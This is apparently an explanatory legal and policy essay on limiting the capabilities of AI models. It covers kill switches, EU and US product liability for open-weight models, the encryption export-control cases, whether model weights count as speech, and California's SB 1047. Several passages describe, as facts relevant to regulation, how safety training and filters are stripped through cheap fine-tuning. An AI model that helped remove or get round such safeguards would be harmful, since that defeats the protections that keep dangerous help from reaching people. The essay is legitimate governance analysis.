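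A kill switch could mean a switch for someone who wants a machine to stop, or one that stops it even when the user wants it to continue. The British group mentioned off-switches of the first kind, as a way for designers to respect people's rights. Every open-weight model already has one, since whoever is running it can close the program. The second kind must be controlled by someone other than the user, such as the developer of a hosted model. A developer could put a remote switch into the software it publishes with an open-weight model, but users could delete it, as they deleted the safety filter from Stable Diffusion.

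Chesterman connects kill switches with a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society could control it but doesn't know what harm it will do, and by the time the harm is clear, control has become slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping decisions reversible. A hosted release fits that advice well, unlike publishing a model's weights.

Other parts of the resolution fit AI models awkwardly. Parliament's suggested definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", which a set of downloadable files lacks, though many of its other recommendations also mention AI. Parliament also stressed the importance of lawful reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works), which helps competition and repair but makes it easier for owners to alter a machine. It suggested that a trainer's liability should grow with the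 length of a robot's training. For AI models, this would sensibly put most of the liability on the original developer, but very little on someone who removed a model's safeguards with a few hours of fine-tuning.

### How far the analogy holds

A hosted model meets two of the three conditions fairly well. Few companies run the most capable hosted models, and a government can find them, although there is no single manufacturer. Customers can alter the model only in ways that the host permits. Hosting resembles the leasing of Asimov's robots, because the company keeps the machine and can withdraw it. But unlike those robots, a hosted model doesn't need its safeguards in order to work. The UK's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards switched off, and the model worked very well. The safeguards therefore stay in place only if the company decides to keep them. As in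 "Little Lost Robot", a company could supply a favoured customer with a less restricted version, so a regulator would need to inspect what the company actually runs.

With an open-weight model, a government can still find the original developer, but anyone with a copy can alter it as they like and so become a manufacturer too. To match Asimov's robots, the model would have to break down when anyone tried to remove its limits. The usual limits can be removed without breaking the model. OpenAI's staff trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and it still worked. Filtering the training data is sturdier, but only because the missing knowledge is hard to put back, and the model works well with or without it.

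The best argument for the analogy is that only a few firms can afford to train the largest models. If a legislature could command all of them, it could require the same limit in every such model before publication. A developer would have to get the limit right only once, because every download is a copy, whereas a robot factory has to build its safety device into each robot. People who fine-tune the model start from the same weights, so their versions also lack whatever the developer left out. Most of them want a better customer service assistant or coding tool and have no reason to spend money restoring knowledge about pathogens. A built-in limit could therefore cover the great majority of copies in use without inspectors visiting their owners.

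The best case against it is that the few firms are not all under one government, and the few copies that escape the limit may be the ones that matter. An American or European statute would not cover the Chinese developers of the strongest open-weight models unless China adopted a similar rule, and falling costs will increase the number of firms to regulate. Calvin could also find and destroy the one robot that Asimov's company had altered, whereas nobody can round up the copies of an altered open-weight model after it is published.

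## Product safety and product liability law

The British group's rule classifies robots as products, and the law already limits what dangerous products can do. Enforcing those limits rarely requires monitoring users, because manufacturers must build the limits in and pay for the harm if they don't.

### How product law works on a lawnmower

A safety rule can ban the sale of any lawnmower whose blade doesn't stop within a few seconds of the user letting go of the handle. Inspectors can enforce the rule by testing a few mowers from the factory, without visiting the millions of gardeners who get a safer machine.

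Someone injured by a mower that complies with every rule can still claim that its design is defective, meaning that every mower of that model has the same danger. In many US states they must point to a reasonable alternative design, such as one with a cheap guard that would have kept their foot away from the blade. A warning label helps with dangers that no design can remove, but it rarely excuses a manufacturer for leaving out a guard.

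Manufacturers also have to plan for predictable misuse, such as reaching under a running mower to clear wet grass. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites a 1995 Ohio decision holding that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a defect, although a manufacturer isn't responsible for all misuse. Few courts would hold the manufacturer liable if somebody used a mower as a weapon.

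If the handles turn out to be faulty after sale, the manufacturer can recall the mowers and repair them. It also has to compensate anyone injured by a defective mower, and in the EU and most US states it can be liable even if it was careful.

A gardener can defeat the safety handle on a lawn mower with a piece of string. Product law can still work despite this because few people bother, and each of them alters only one mower. But someone who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can make the altered version available to everyone.

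### The European directive

The EU will soon apply new liability rules to software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive, and member states must have national rules in place by 9 December 2026. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products placed on the market after that date.

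Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server. This includes AI systems, whose providers count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Services themselves fall outside the directive. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes distinguishing products from services by who mainly uses the software, meaning who chooses it, decides when to run it, enters the prompts and checks the output. Under this test, a companion chatbot is a product because its customer does these things. A hospital that uses AI to look for cancer provides a service to the patient, but the AI is still a product for which its developer may be liable. The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this.

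The directive does not mention weights. It excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and "the mere source code of software". A developer could argue that weights are also mere information, because they are a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. Hacker and Holweg assume that the directive covers AI models. That seems the better reading, since a program on a disk does nothing by itself either.

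Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable use, including mistakes by children and distracted people. But the preamble describes such use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and poisoning someone is not lawful. It would therefore be hard to argue that a model was defective because it helped a poisoner. If a product is defective for some other reason, a stranger's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. For example, a manufacturer can owe full compensation for damage a hacker caused by exploiting a security flaw in its product.

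Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they don't use purely for work, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work at all. A company cannot claim for its losses when an attacker uses an AI model to break into its network, so the directive gives developers little reason to limit their models' hacking ability.

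### A model given away and then altered

The European Parliament and Council excluded free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". This protects hobbyists and, in principle, non-profit organisations. Software supplied free of charge can still count as commercial. If a company publishes weights to attract customers to its paid hosting, for example, an injured person could argue that the release was commercial.

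The preamble also describes free software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute. Many open-weight models fit this description poorly because their developers withhold the training code and some, like Meta, forbid certain uses. Large companies that publish weights therefore can't be sure the exclusion covers them. Someone who deliberately removes a model's safeguards and posts the result for free has a stronger claim to the exclusion. A company that builds the free model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

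The developer's position also depends on the directive's definition of control. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. A hosted model stays within its developer's control, but the directive also treats a manufacturer as having control if it can supply updates or "authorises or consents to" changes by others.

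A court could read a licence that permits fine-tuning as consent to whatever the modifier does. The developer would then be liable for changes it cannot see or reverse, and could improve its position by forbidding modification in a licence it cannot enforce. But under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition possible or failing to prohibit it. A court might extend this reasoning to models and hold that general permission to strangers is not consent to any particular change. The developer's position is still uncertain, because an express licence is closer to consent than silence is.

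Publishing a corrected version would help the developer in court more than it would help the public. The directive creates no duty to supply updates, but a manufacturer can be liable for harm that a missing safety update would have prevented. The manufacturer is not liable on this ground if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety law has no test of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and also creates a hazard or makes one worse.

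This wording could penalise careful developers. Suppose a developer tests what happens when somebody removes its model's refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and records the result in its risk assessment. If somebody later removes the refusals, the developer has foreseen that change, so it may not count as substantial. A developer that never considered the possibility could more easily shift the blame to the modifier. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns more generally that the prospect of liability discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, even though society depends on them to find those risks.

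Hacker and Holweg want to use one test for the directive and the EU AI Act, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer under the directive. Under their test, removing safeguards by changing the weights normally counts as a substantial modification, however little computation it takes, because it raises the risk. The test would cover someone who spends $200 on undoing safety training, even though this takes far less computation than the European Commission's one-third threshold. But the law firm Freshfields points out that the AI Act does not explicitly apply the concept of substantial modification to general-purpose models.

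### Whether a model is a product in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and it developed around physical goods. An influential 1998 restatement of the law defines a product as tangible personal property, but extends the rules to other things that people distribute and use in a sufficiently similar way. The European Law Institute reports that US courts no longer rule out treating software as a product. A Los Angeles jury recently found Meta and YouTube liable for the defective or negligent design of their platforms and for failing to warn users. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who died by suicide claim that ChatGPT coached him. These companies host their services, so the cases may offer little guidance on model weights that a developer has given away.

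In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, offered state legislatures a draft law. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) would classify an advanced general-purpose model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. Courts would still use each state's existing tests for defects, with some additional factors.

The bill covers more developers than its sponsors say. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a summary for legislators, lists 10^26 FLOP of training as a condition for coverage and says startups are exempt. Under the bill itself, developers who train above that threshold are covered, but so is anyone who "develops, maintains, or controls" a frontier model. The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities, with no minimum amount of computation. The model must work across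 at least two kinds of mental task and be capable of causing death or other serious harm without meaningful human control. A startup that fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model could therefore be covered.

The bill is much clearer than the directive about altered models. To escape liability, the original developer must prove that someone substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, and neither does a change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". A developer could hardly claim that it did not foresee someone removing a model's refusals. Leaving the subject out of its risk assessment would not help, because the test includes what it should have known.

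When judging whether a model is defective, a court would consider how well its safeguards resist removal by fine-tuning, along with testing before release, monitoring afterwards and the means of withdrawing the model. A developer of open-weight models can do the testing but cannot monitor or withdraw copies on other people's computers. The bill would not ban open-weight models, since a court would weigh these factors, but it would make them harder to defend in court.

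It would also apply to any harm that occurred after it took effect, even if the developer had released the model years earlier. People harmed by existing copies could then be compensated. But the developer could no longer make those copies safer, so liability for them would not improve any model.

A companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would treat advanced AI as an ultra-hazardous activity and impose strict liability for catastrophes, so injured people would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

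Other legislators have drafted similar rules. *H.792* (2026), a bill introduced in the Vermont Legislature, counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, treats anyone who substantially modifies an AI product as a developer, but according to a summary by PolicyRisk, only unauthorised changes count as substantial. Someone who fine-tunes a model under a licence that permits all changes might therefore never count as a developer on that ground, which would make it harder for the original developer to shift blame to them.

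### Three firms and one injury

Suppose that in 2027 a developer publishes the weights of a general model as part of its business. The model normally refuses to recommend doses of dangerous medicines. A second firm, the modifier, fine-tunes the model to answer medical questions directly and sells the result. The fine-tuning weakens the refusals. A third firm, the deployer, uses the altered model in a health advice app that it sells under its own name. The app recommends a dangerous dose to a customer. She takes it, and the dose damages her liver.

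Under the directive, the customer can most easily claim against the deployer. She runs the app herself, so it is a product by the European Law Institute's criteria, and a firm that puts its name on a product counts as its manufacturer. The deployer is also liable for defective components that it built into the app. If its staff had consulted the model and advised her by telephone, she would have received a service instead, and would have to claim against the other two firms under the directive or sue the deployer for negligence.

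A firm that modifies a model is liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, or of a new product if its changes were substantial and outside the original developer's control. It can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. A firm that put a new engine in a mower, for example, could show that the defect was in the old blade. This would be hard to prove for a model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model and nobody can easily identify which ones produce a dose recommendation.

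To decide whether the developer is liable, Hacker and Holweg would compare the original model with the modified one. The developer is liable if the original gives the harmful answer significantly often, and otherwise only the modifier is. Both may be liable if both contributed. The original in this example usually refused, so the developer would probably not be liable.

The comparison is practical, but it measures a model's default behaviour, not its capability. A developer whose model has refusals that are easy to remove would do as well as one that filtered dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Hacker and Holweg do accept elsewhere that a developer can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration. A court could also treat the developer's licence as consent to the fine-tuning, and the developer could then no longer argue in its defence that the defect arose later.

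The customer can claim the full amount from any firm that is liable, and that firm can then seek a contribution from the others. She has to prove that the app's defect caused her injury, which may be difficult because she decided to take the medicine. Under the directive, courts can order the firms to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

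If the developer is in China and has no importer or representative in the EU, a claimant will probably do better to sue a deployer in Europe. A deployer that expects such claims has a reason to choose its models carefully, so the law can put some pressure on foreign developers through their European customers.

For a design-defect claim in the United States, she would first have to persuade the court that the app or the model is a product. She could then argue that the deployer should have checked recommended doses against a medical database and that the modifier should have trained the model to keep refusing dangerous requests, both of which are plausible alternative designs. Her claim against the developer is weaker. Filtering medical knowledge out of the training data would have made the model much less useful to doctors, and keeping the model hosted would arguably have changed how it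 was distributed, not how it was designed.

The developer would also argue that the modifier had changed the product. In many states this defence fails if the change was foreseeable, and fine-tuning is foreseeable when a developer publishes weights for people to adapt. The Future of Life Institute's bill would put the burden of proof on a developer that used this defence. All three firms could be jointly liable if the court found the model defective and each had helped to cause the harm.

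### The argument from certain misuse

The case for making developers pay for misuse starts with large numbers. Suppose that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing a model in some serious way, and that 3 million people use it. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,000,000 ≈ 95%.

Asking each person to behave responsibly will not bring the harm close to zero, but the designer can change the product once for everybody, as a mower manufacturer does by fitting a stopping handle to every machine. Supporters of liability conclude that the designer, as the party best placed to prevent the harm, should pay for it. They add that liability is not a ban, because the maker of a product that does more good than harm can raise the price and pay the claims.

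The argument works better for carelessness than for malice. A tired gardener does not try to defeat the handle, but a poisoner will look for a way around a refusal, and with an open-weight model can keep trying in private until something works. The developer can reliably prevent this only by leaving the capability out or not releasing the weights. A developer that gives its model away also has no price it can raise to cover liability, and a catastrophe could cost far more than the company is worth. Once damages are enough to bankrupt the company, increasing them adds no deterrence.

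In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht objects that a general tool has no single safe design. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor for children also make it useful to criminals. Under liability law, the developer must pay for the harm but gets no credit for the children the model taught. This is a good objection to strict liability for everything a model does, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law partly because it takes more account of benefits to the wider public.

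In a design-defect claim, the injured person needs to identify only one affordable change that would have prevented her injury, not describe a perfectly safe model. Such a change may exist for biological weapons, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered the relevant knowledge out of small models without making them noticeably worse at other subjects. Hacking has no obvious equivalent, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. American courts often weigh a design's risks against its benefits, but the European Law Institute notes that whether courts may do so under the EU rules is still disputed.

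Leicht's other objection concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent may have vague instructions or work for several people at once, so its actions can be hard to trace to anyone's decision. Legislators can still decide who pays for the harm. Under the directive, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and under the model bill a developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model acted autonomously. But Leicht also doubts that developers can prevent what they cannot predict. These rules do not help them do so, though they may lead developers to release fewer agents. With an open-weight agent, the victim may be unable to find out which model it used or who started it.

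### Why a copied file cannot be recalled

Downloaded AI models are much harder to recall than cars. A carmaker that discovers faulty brakes knows how many cars it built and can find most of the owners through registration records. The owners usually want working brakes, so they bring their cars in, and the repair lasts. The developer of a downloaded model has no list of the copies, and each copy can be copied again. The people who most want a dangerous capability are the least likely to give it up, and a repair to the model can be undone.

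Repairing 90% of recalled cars removes roughly 90% of the danger, but deleting 90% of the copies of a model may remove hardly any, because anyone who still wants the model can copy one of the rest. The EU AI Act lets regulators withdraw a model from the market, but they too have to act through companies they can find. The directive itself contains no power of recall and treats a recall only as one of the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether a product was defective.

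In the three-firm example, the deployer could correct its app overnight for every customer, because it hosts the model. The modifier could ask the firms that bought its version to stop using it. The developer could publish safer weights, but anyone who kept the old ones could fine-tune them for medical advice again.

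## Encryption software and the free speech question

In the 1990s the US government tried to control encryption software, which, like a released AI model, is a file that anyone can copy. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government listed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use it freely at home but needed a State Department licence to send it abroad.

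### How PGP left the country

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote a free program called PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy") that let ordinary people encrypt their email. Acquaintances put it on the internet, and people in other countries were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years on suspicion of exporting a munition. They dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, and by then nobody could have retrieved the copies.

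Under the export rules, customs officers could stop a disk containing an encryption program but not a book containing the same program. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code (the text that programmers write and read) as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or the academic paper describing it. Bernstein sued under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

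A federal district court agreed with Bernstein that source code is speech, like mathematical or musical notation. It suggested that object code, the ones and zeros into which a computer translates source code, is speech too. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also ruled for him, but more narrowly. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The judges replied that cryptographers also write source code for each other to read, much as economists draw graphs. They expressly left open whether object code is speech.

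The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew its opinion, which therefore binds no court. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Rozenshtein calls the outcome a settlement, while Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the government withdrew the case. But the rest of the suit lasted until 2003, when a judge dismissed it after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

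Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. But the export rules had just changed, so the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the controls were constitutional.

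No appeals court decision that remains in force struck down the export controls on encryption software, though people often remember the encryption cases as establishing that "code is speech" and ending the controls. Rozenshtein reads *Bernstein* as showing only that something can be code and still be speech.

### What the controls achieved

In January 2000 the government let companies export most retail encryption products, whatever their strength, after a single technical review. People could also post freely available source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address.

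Until the late 1990s, companies could generally export only weak encryption, typically with keys 40 bits long. An attacker who tries every 40-bit key has to check at most 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American version and 40-bit keys in its international one, so the American version had

2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88 ≈ 3 × 10^26

times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke the international version's encryption of a single message in eight days, using idle computers.

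The 40-bit rule was a capability limit because it required the encryption in exported products to be weak enough for a well-equipped government to break. Companies such as Netscape complied because they had offices, customers and sales to lose. As a result, strong encryption reached most ordinary customers abroad years later than it otherwise would have. The delay presumably helped American intelligence agencies, though how much they learned because of it is not public.

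The controls did not keep strong encryption from people who went looking for it, since those people could download PGP or buy a foreign product. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The controls mostly weakened the security of people who used whatever encryption came with their browser, and the damage outlasted them. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use export-strength keys, because programmers had never removed the old option.

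### The DVD code

Film studios encrypt DVDs so that only licensed players can show them. In 1999 a group that included Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted the code online. The studios sued him under a 1998 federal law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit cited *Bernstein* and accepted that the First Amendment applied to the code. It still upheld the order against posting the code, because the law targeted what the program did and restricted expression only incidentally. Mark and Scher list several later cases in which courts, for similar reasons, upheld restrictions on software, including software for making untraceable guns.

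Corley had also argued that an order would be pointless because DeCSS was already all over the internet. The trial judge admitted this troubled him but decided that refusing an order would reward people for spreading the code. The code kept spreading. Protesters printed it on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem, and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University kept an online gallery of versions. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. VideoLAN, a French non-profit that makes a popular free media player, has for years offered a code library that does the same job as DeCSS.

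The law worked much better against companies. In 2004 a federal court in California ruled against 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software, and the company closed that year. People could still copy DVDs, but not with software from an ordinary American shop. A ban on publishing the weights of an AI model could similarly survive in court and keep the model out of mainstream products while copies continued to circulate.

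### Are model weights speech?

The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software is speech, let alone whether model weights are. If weights are not speech, the First Amendment leaves legislatures fairly free to restrict their publication. If they are, the result depends on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, a law must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling government interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy. It requires only that the law serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden speech much more than necessary.

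Rozenshtein argues that there is no general right to distribute weights. In this view, code counts as speech only when people use it as they use other forms of communication. Conveying information about itself does not make a thing speech, because everything does that. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. Handing it over may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. People do not communicate by sending each other weights. Even a skilled engineer cannot read the numbers, and their main use is to control what a machine does. Rozenshtein therefore concludes that publishing weights is usually not speech, but allows exceptions, such as publishing them to protest AI regulation.

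The weakest step in the argument is the inference that model weights are unprotected because people can't read them. People can't read the raw data of a digital photograph either, but a government couldn't use that to defend banning the photograph. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on selling a video game would violate players' rights even if the game's object code is not speech. Users of AI models may have a similar right, but Rozenshtein replies that most of them use hosted models and don't need the weights. That is a poor answer for users who want to keep their questions private from the host or change the model in ways the host forbids.

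Rozenshtein later made a second argument with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* defends a California safety bill by arguing that it would restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable, not because of anything they express. Similarly, a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone can read weights, and *Corley* supports it. But a language model does most things by producing text, so what it does is hard to separate from expression. Rozenshtein, Salib and Bloomfield answer that the text is generally not any person's expression, because a chatbot's output can include facts its makers don't know and opinions they reject.

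In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) disputes that answer by appealing to the rights of listeners. The Supreme Court has repeatedly recognised a right to receive information. In 1965, for example, it struck down a rule that made people send in a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Barthold concludes that Americans have a right to read what a model writes, whether or not a person wrote it. One of the first judges to consider the question, in a 2025 case about a teenager's suicide, was not convinced that a chatbot's words are speech. Even if Barthold is right, a right to read a model's answers does not obviously include a right to own a copy of the model, particularly when a hosted version would give the same answers.

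The most direct case for protecting weights comes from Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Paradis argues in four steps:

1. A language model's training data consists of speech.
2. Developers make editorial judgements when they choose and weight this data.
3. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a curated compilation of other people's speech as expression, even when algorithms do the curating.
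4. Turning speech into numbers does not remove its protection, so laws that restrict the making or publication of language models must pass strict scrutiny.

Paradis points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. But this example also shows the weak point in the third step. A newspaper's readers see the articles its editor selected, but a model's users never see the training data, and the same model can produce arguments for either channel's view on request. A model trained on almost everything its developer could collect expresses much less of a viewpoint than a newspaper does.

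Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running models, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably does not protect the weights. Paradis takes nearly the opposite view, treating weights as a form of pure speech and algorithms as mere instructions, which governments can regulate more easily. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect in *Bernstein*. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the court left the question open and its opinion has no legal force. Rozenshtein gives a better reason for treating weights like object code, which is that people seldom communicate in either.

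How a law limits capabilities could matter as much as the legal status of weights. A ban on publishing models that can help someone make a biological weapon resembles the DVD law, because it depends on what the model can do. A law that required developers to remove virology papers from their training data would tell them what to leave out of a collection of other people's writing, and Paradis's argument is strongest against a law of this kind. Yet in the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, removing such documents produced a more durable limit than other methods did. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by setting a test the finished model must pass and letting developers decide how to pass it.

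### Is a licence to publish weights a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards, and US courts presume that it is unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage, and they expect courts to apply that test to any attempt to classify AI research as secret.

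Courts rarely block publication in advance, but in 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published a letter on the same subject, which the court order could not undo, and the government dropped its case.

A licensing system, unlike an outright ban, allows speech once an official approves it. If weights are speech, Mark and Scher would classify a requirement to get a licence before publishing them as an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept such restraints if the standards for approval are clear, the agency decides promptly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. Courts do not require these safeguards for rules that apply regardless of content and regulate only the time, place or manner of speech.

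A safety test for AI models may not count as such a rule, because a tester has to read what a model writes about biology to find out whether it can help with a biological weapon. Mark and Scher accept that a court might therefore apply strict scrutiny, but they think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills such as conflict resolution. By analogy, publishing a dangerous model gives terrorists something useful. But the law in that case covered only help given to particular groups or coordinated with them, not independent speech. Someone who publishes weights offers them to everybody, so a court could easily find the comparison too loose.

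In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. Mark and Scher likewise advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection. This approach is sensible because, if courts decide that weights are not speech, developers will merely have had a fairer procedure than the Constitution required.

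A fair procedure cannot save a law whose substance fails strict scrutiny, though, and it could also be risky when applied to model weights. The courts developed several of these safeguards in a 1965 case about film censorship. If a cinema shows an obscene film because a censor missed a deadline, a court can stop later screenings, but no ruling can recall weights that a developer was free to publish because an agency missed its deadline. A legislature could instead send the case to a judge when the agency misses its deadline and bar publication until the judge rules. This would better protect against an irreversible mistake, but the longer the judge takes, the more the delay resembles the restraint that the safeguards are supposed to prevent.

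Federal agencies also need authority from Congress, and under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine that authority must be clear for decisions of great importance. Mark and Scher expect that, because of this doctrine, Congress would have to pass a new statute before an agency could license AI models. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of the Court's rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

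### Where the comparison with encryption fails

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can hide evidence with it, but it lets everyone else bank and shop safely, so the government could abandon most of its controls without a disaster. A model that helps its user break into other people's computers creates a more direct danger to others, even though defenders can use it too. The spread of PGP is therefore good evidence that export rules cannot recall copies, but it gives little reason to expect only minor harm from copies of such a model. The greater danger should also help a government justify a restriction in court.

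It is also much harder to make a leading AI model than an encryption program. One student could write Snuffle, and a competent programmer could recreate it from the paper. A developer of a leading model needs large numbers of scarce chips, and a paper describing the model does not give readers its weights. The gap for printed books would not help much either, because a model with 100 billion weights would fill 50 million pages at 2,000 numbers to a page. The need for chips lets governments act against chip suppliers and a small number of developers before the model exists, which they could not do with encryption. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

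Chip scarcity is much less of an obstacle to people who fine-tune a model somebody else has trained. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares export controls on AI to restricting access to a factory "while the blueprints are posted online". The comparison overstates how well the controls work, because someone who downloads weights has the finished product and doesn't need the factory.

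## California's SB 1047 and the disclosure laws that followed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047, was meant to apply before a developer gives up the only copy of a model. It would have barred developers from releasing the largest models, for download or as a hosted service, if the models posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Both houses passed Senator Scott Wiener's bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws, which mainly require developers to publish and report information.

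### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was below the compute threshold.

From 2027, a state agency would have updated the FLOP threshold every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. The two thresholds coincide when 10^18 FLOP cost one dollar, because 10^26 FLOP then cost $100 million. If the price then halved, a developer could use 2 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied. Cheaper computing would therefore have exempted increasingly large training runs, even as better methods let developers get more capability from each run.

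Anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune a covered model would have become a developer with the same duties as the original one. The original developer would have kept some responsibility after smaller changes, because many of its duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and some copies fine-tuned by others.

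The clause on fine-tuned copies seems to contain a drafting mistake. Read literally, it covers only copies that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. The $200 fine-tuning that undid a Llama model's safety training would not have counted, although developers most need to anticipate changes like that. A court might have read the clause more sensibly. The bill would also have required developers to explain how they tested for the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. That requirement had no minimum cost.

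### The ban on unreasonably risky releases

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar gravity counted too.

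Before release, a developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable such a harm, and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

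SB 1047 would not have required models to lack any particular capability. A developer could have hosted a model capable of explaining how to make a pathogen, as long as filters and monitoring kept the risk reasonable. To publish the weights, a developer would have needed good evidence that even a modified version gave little dangerous help. For open-weight models, the bill's ban on releases that posed an unreasonable risk would therefore have worked much like a capability limit at release.

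SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other covered models didn't qualify as "elsewhere", so a developer could not have defended a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous one from a large rival. This would have limited developers' ability to argue that a release added little marginal risk, though they could still have pointed to answers available from smaller models.

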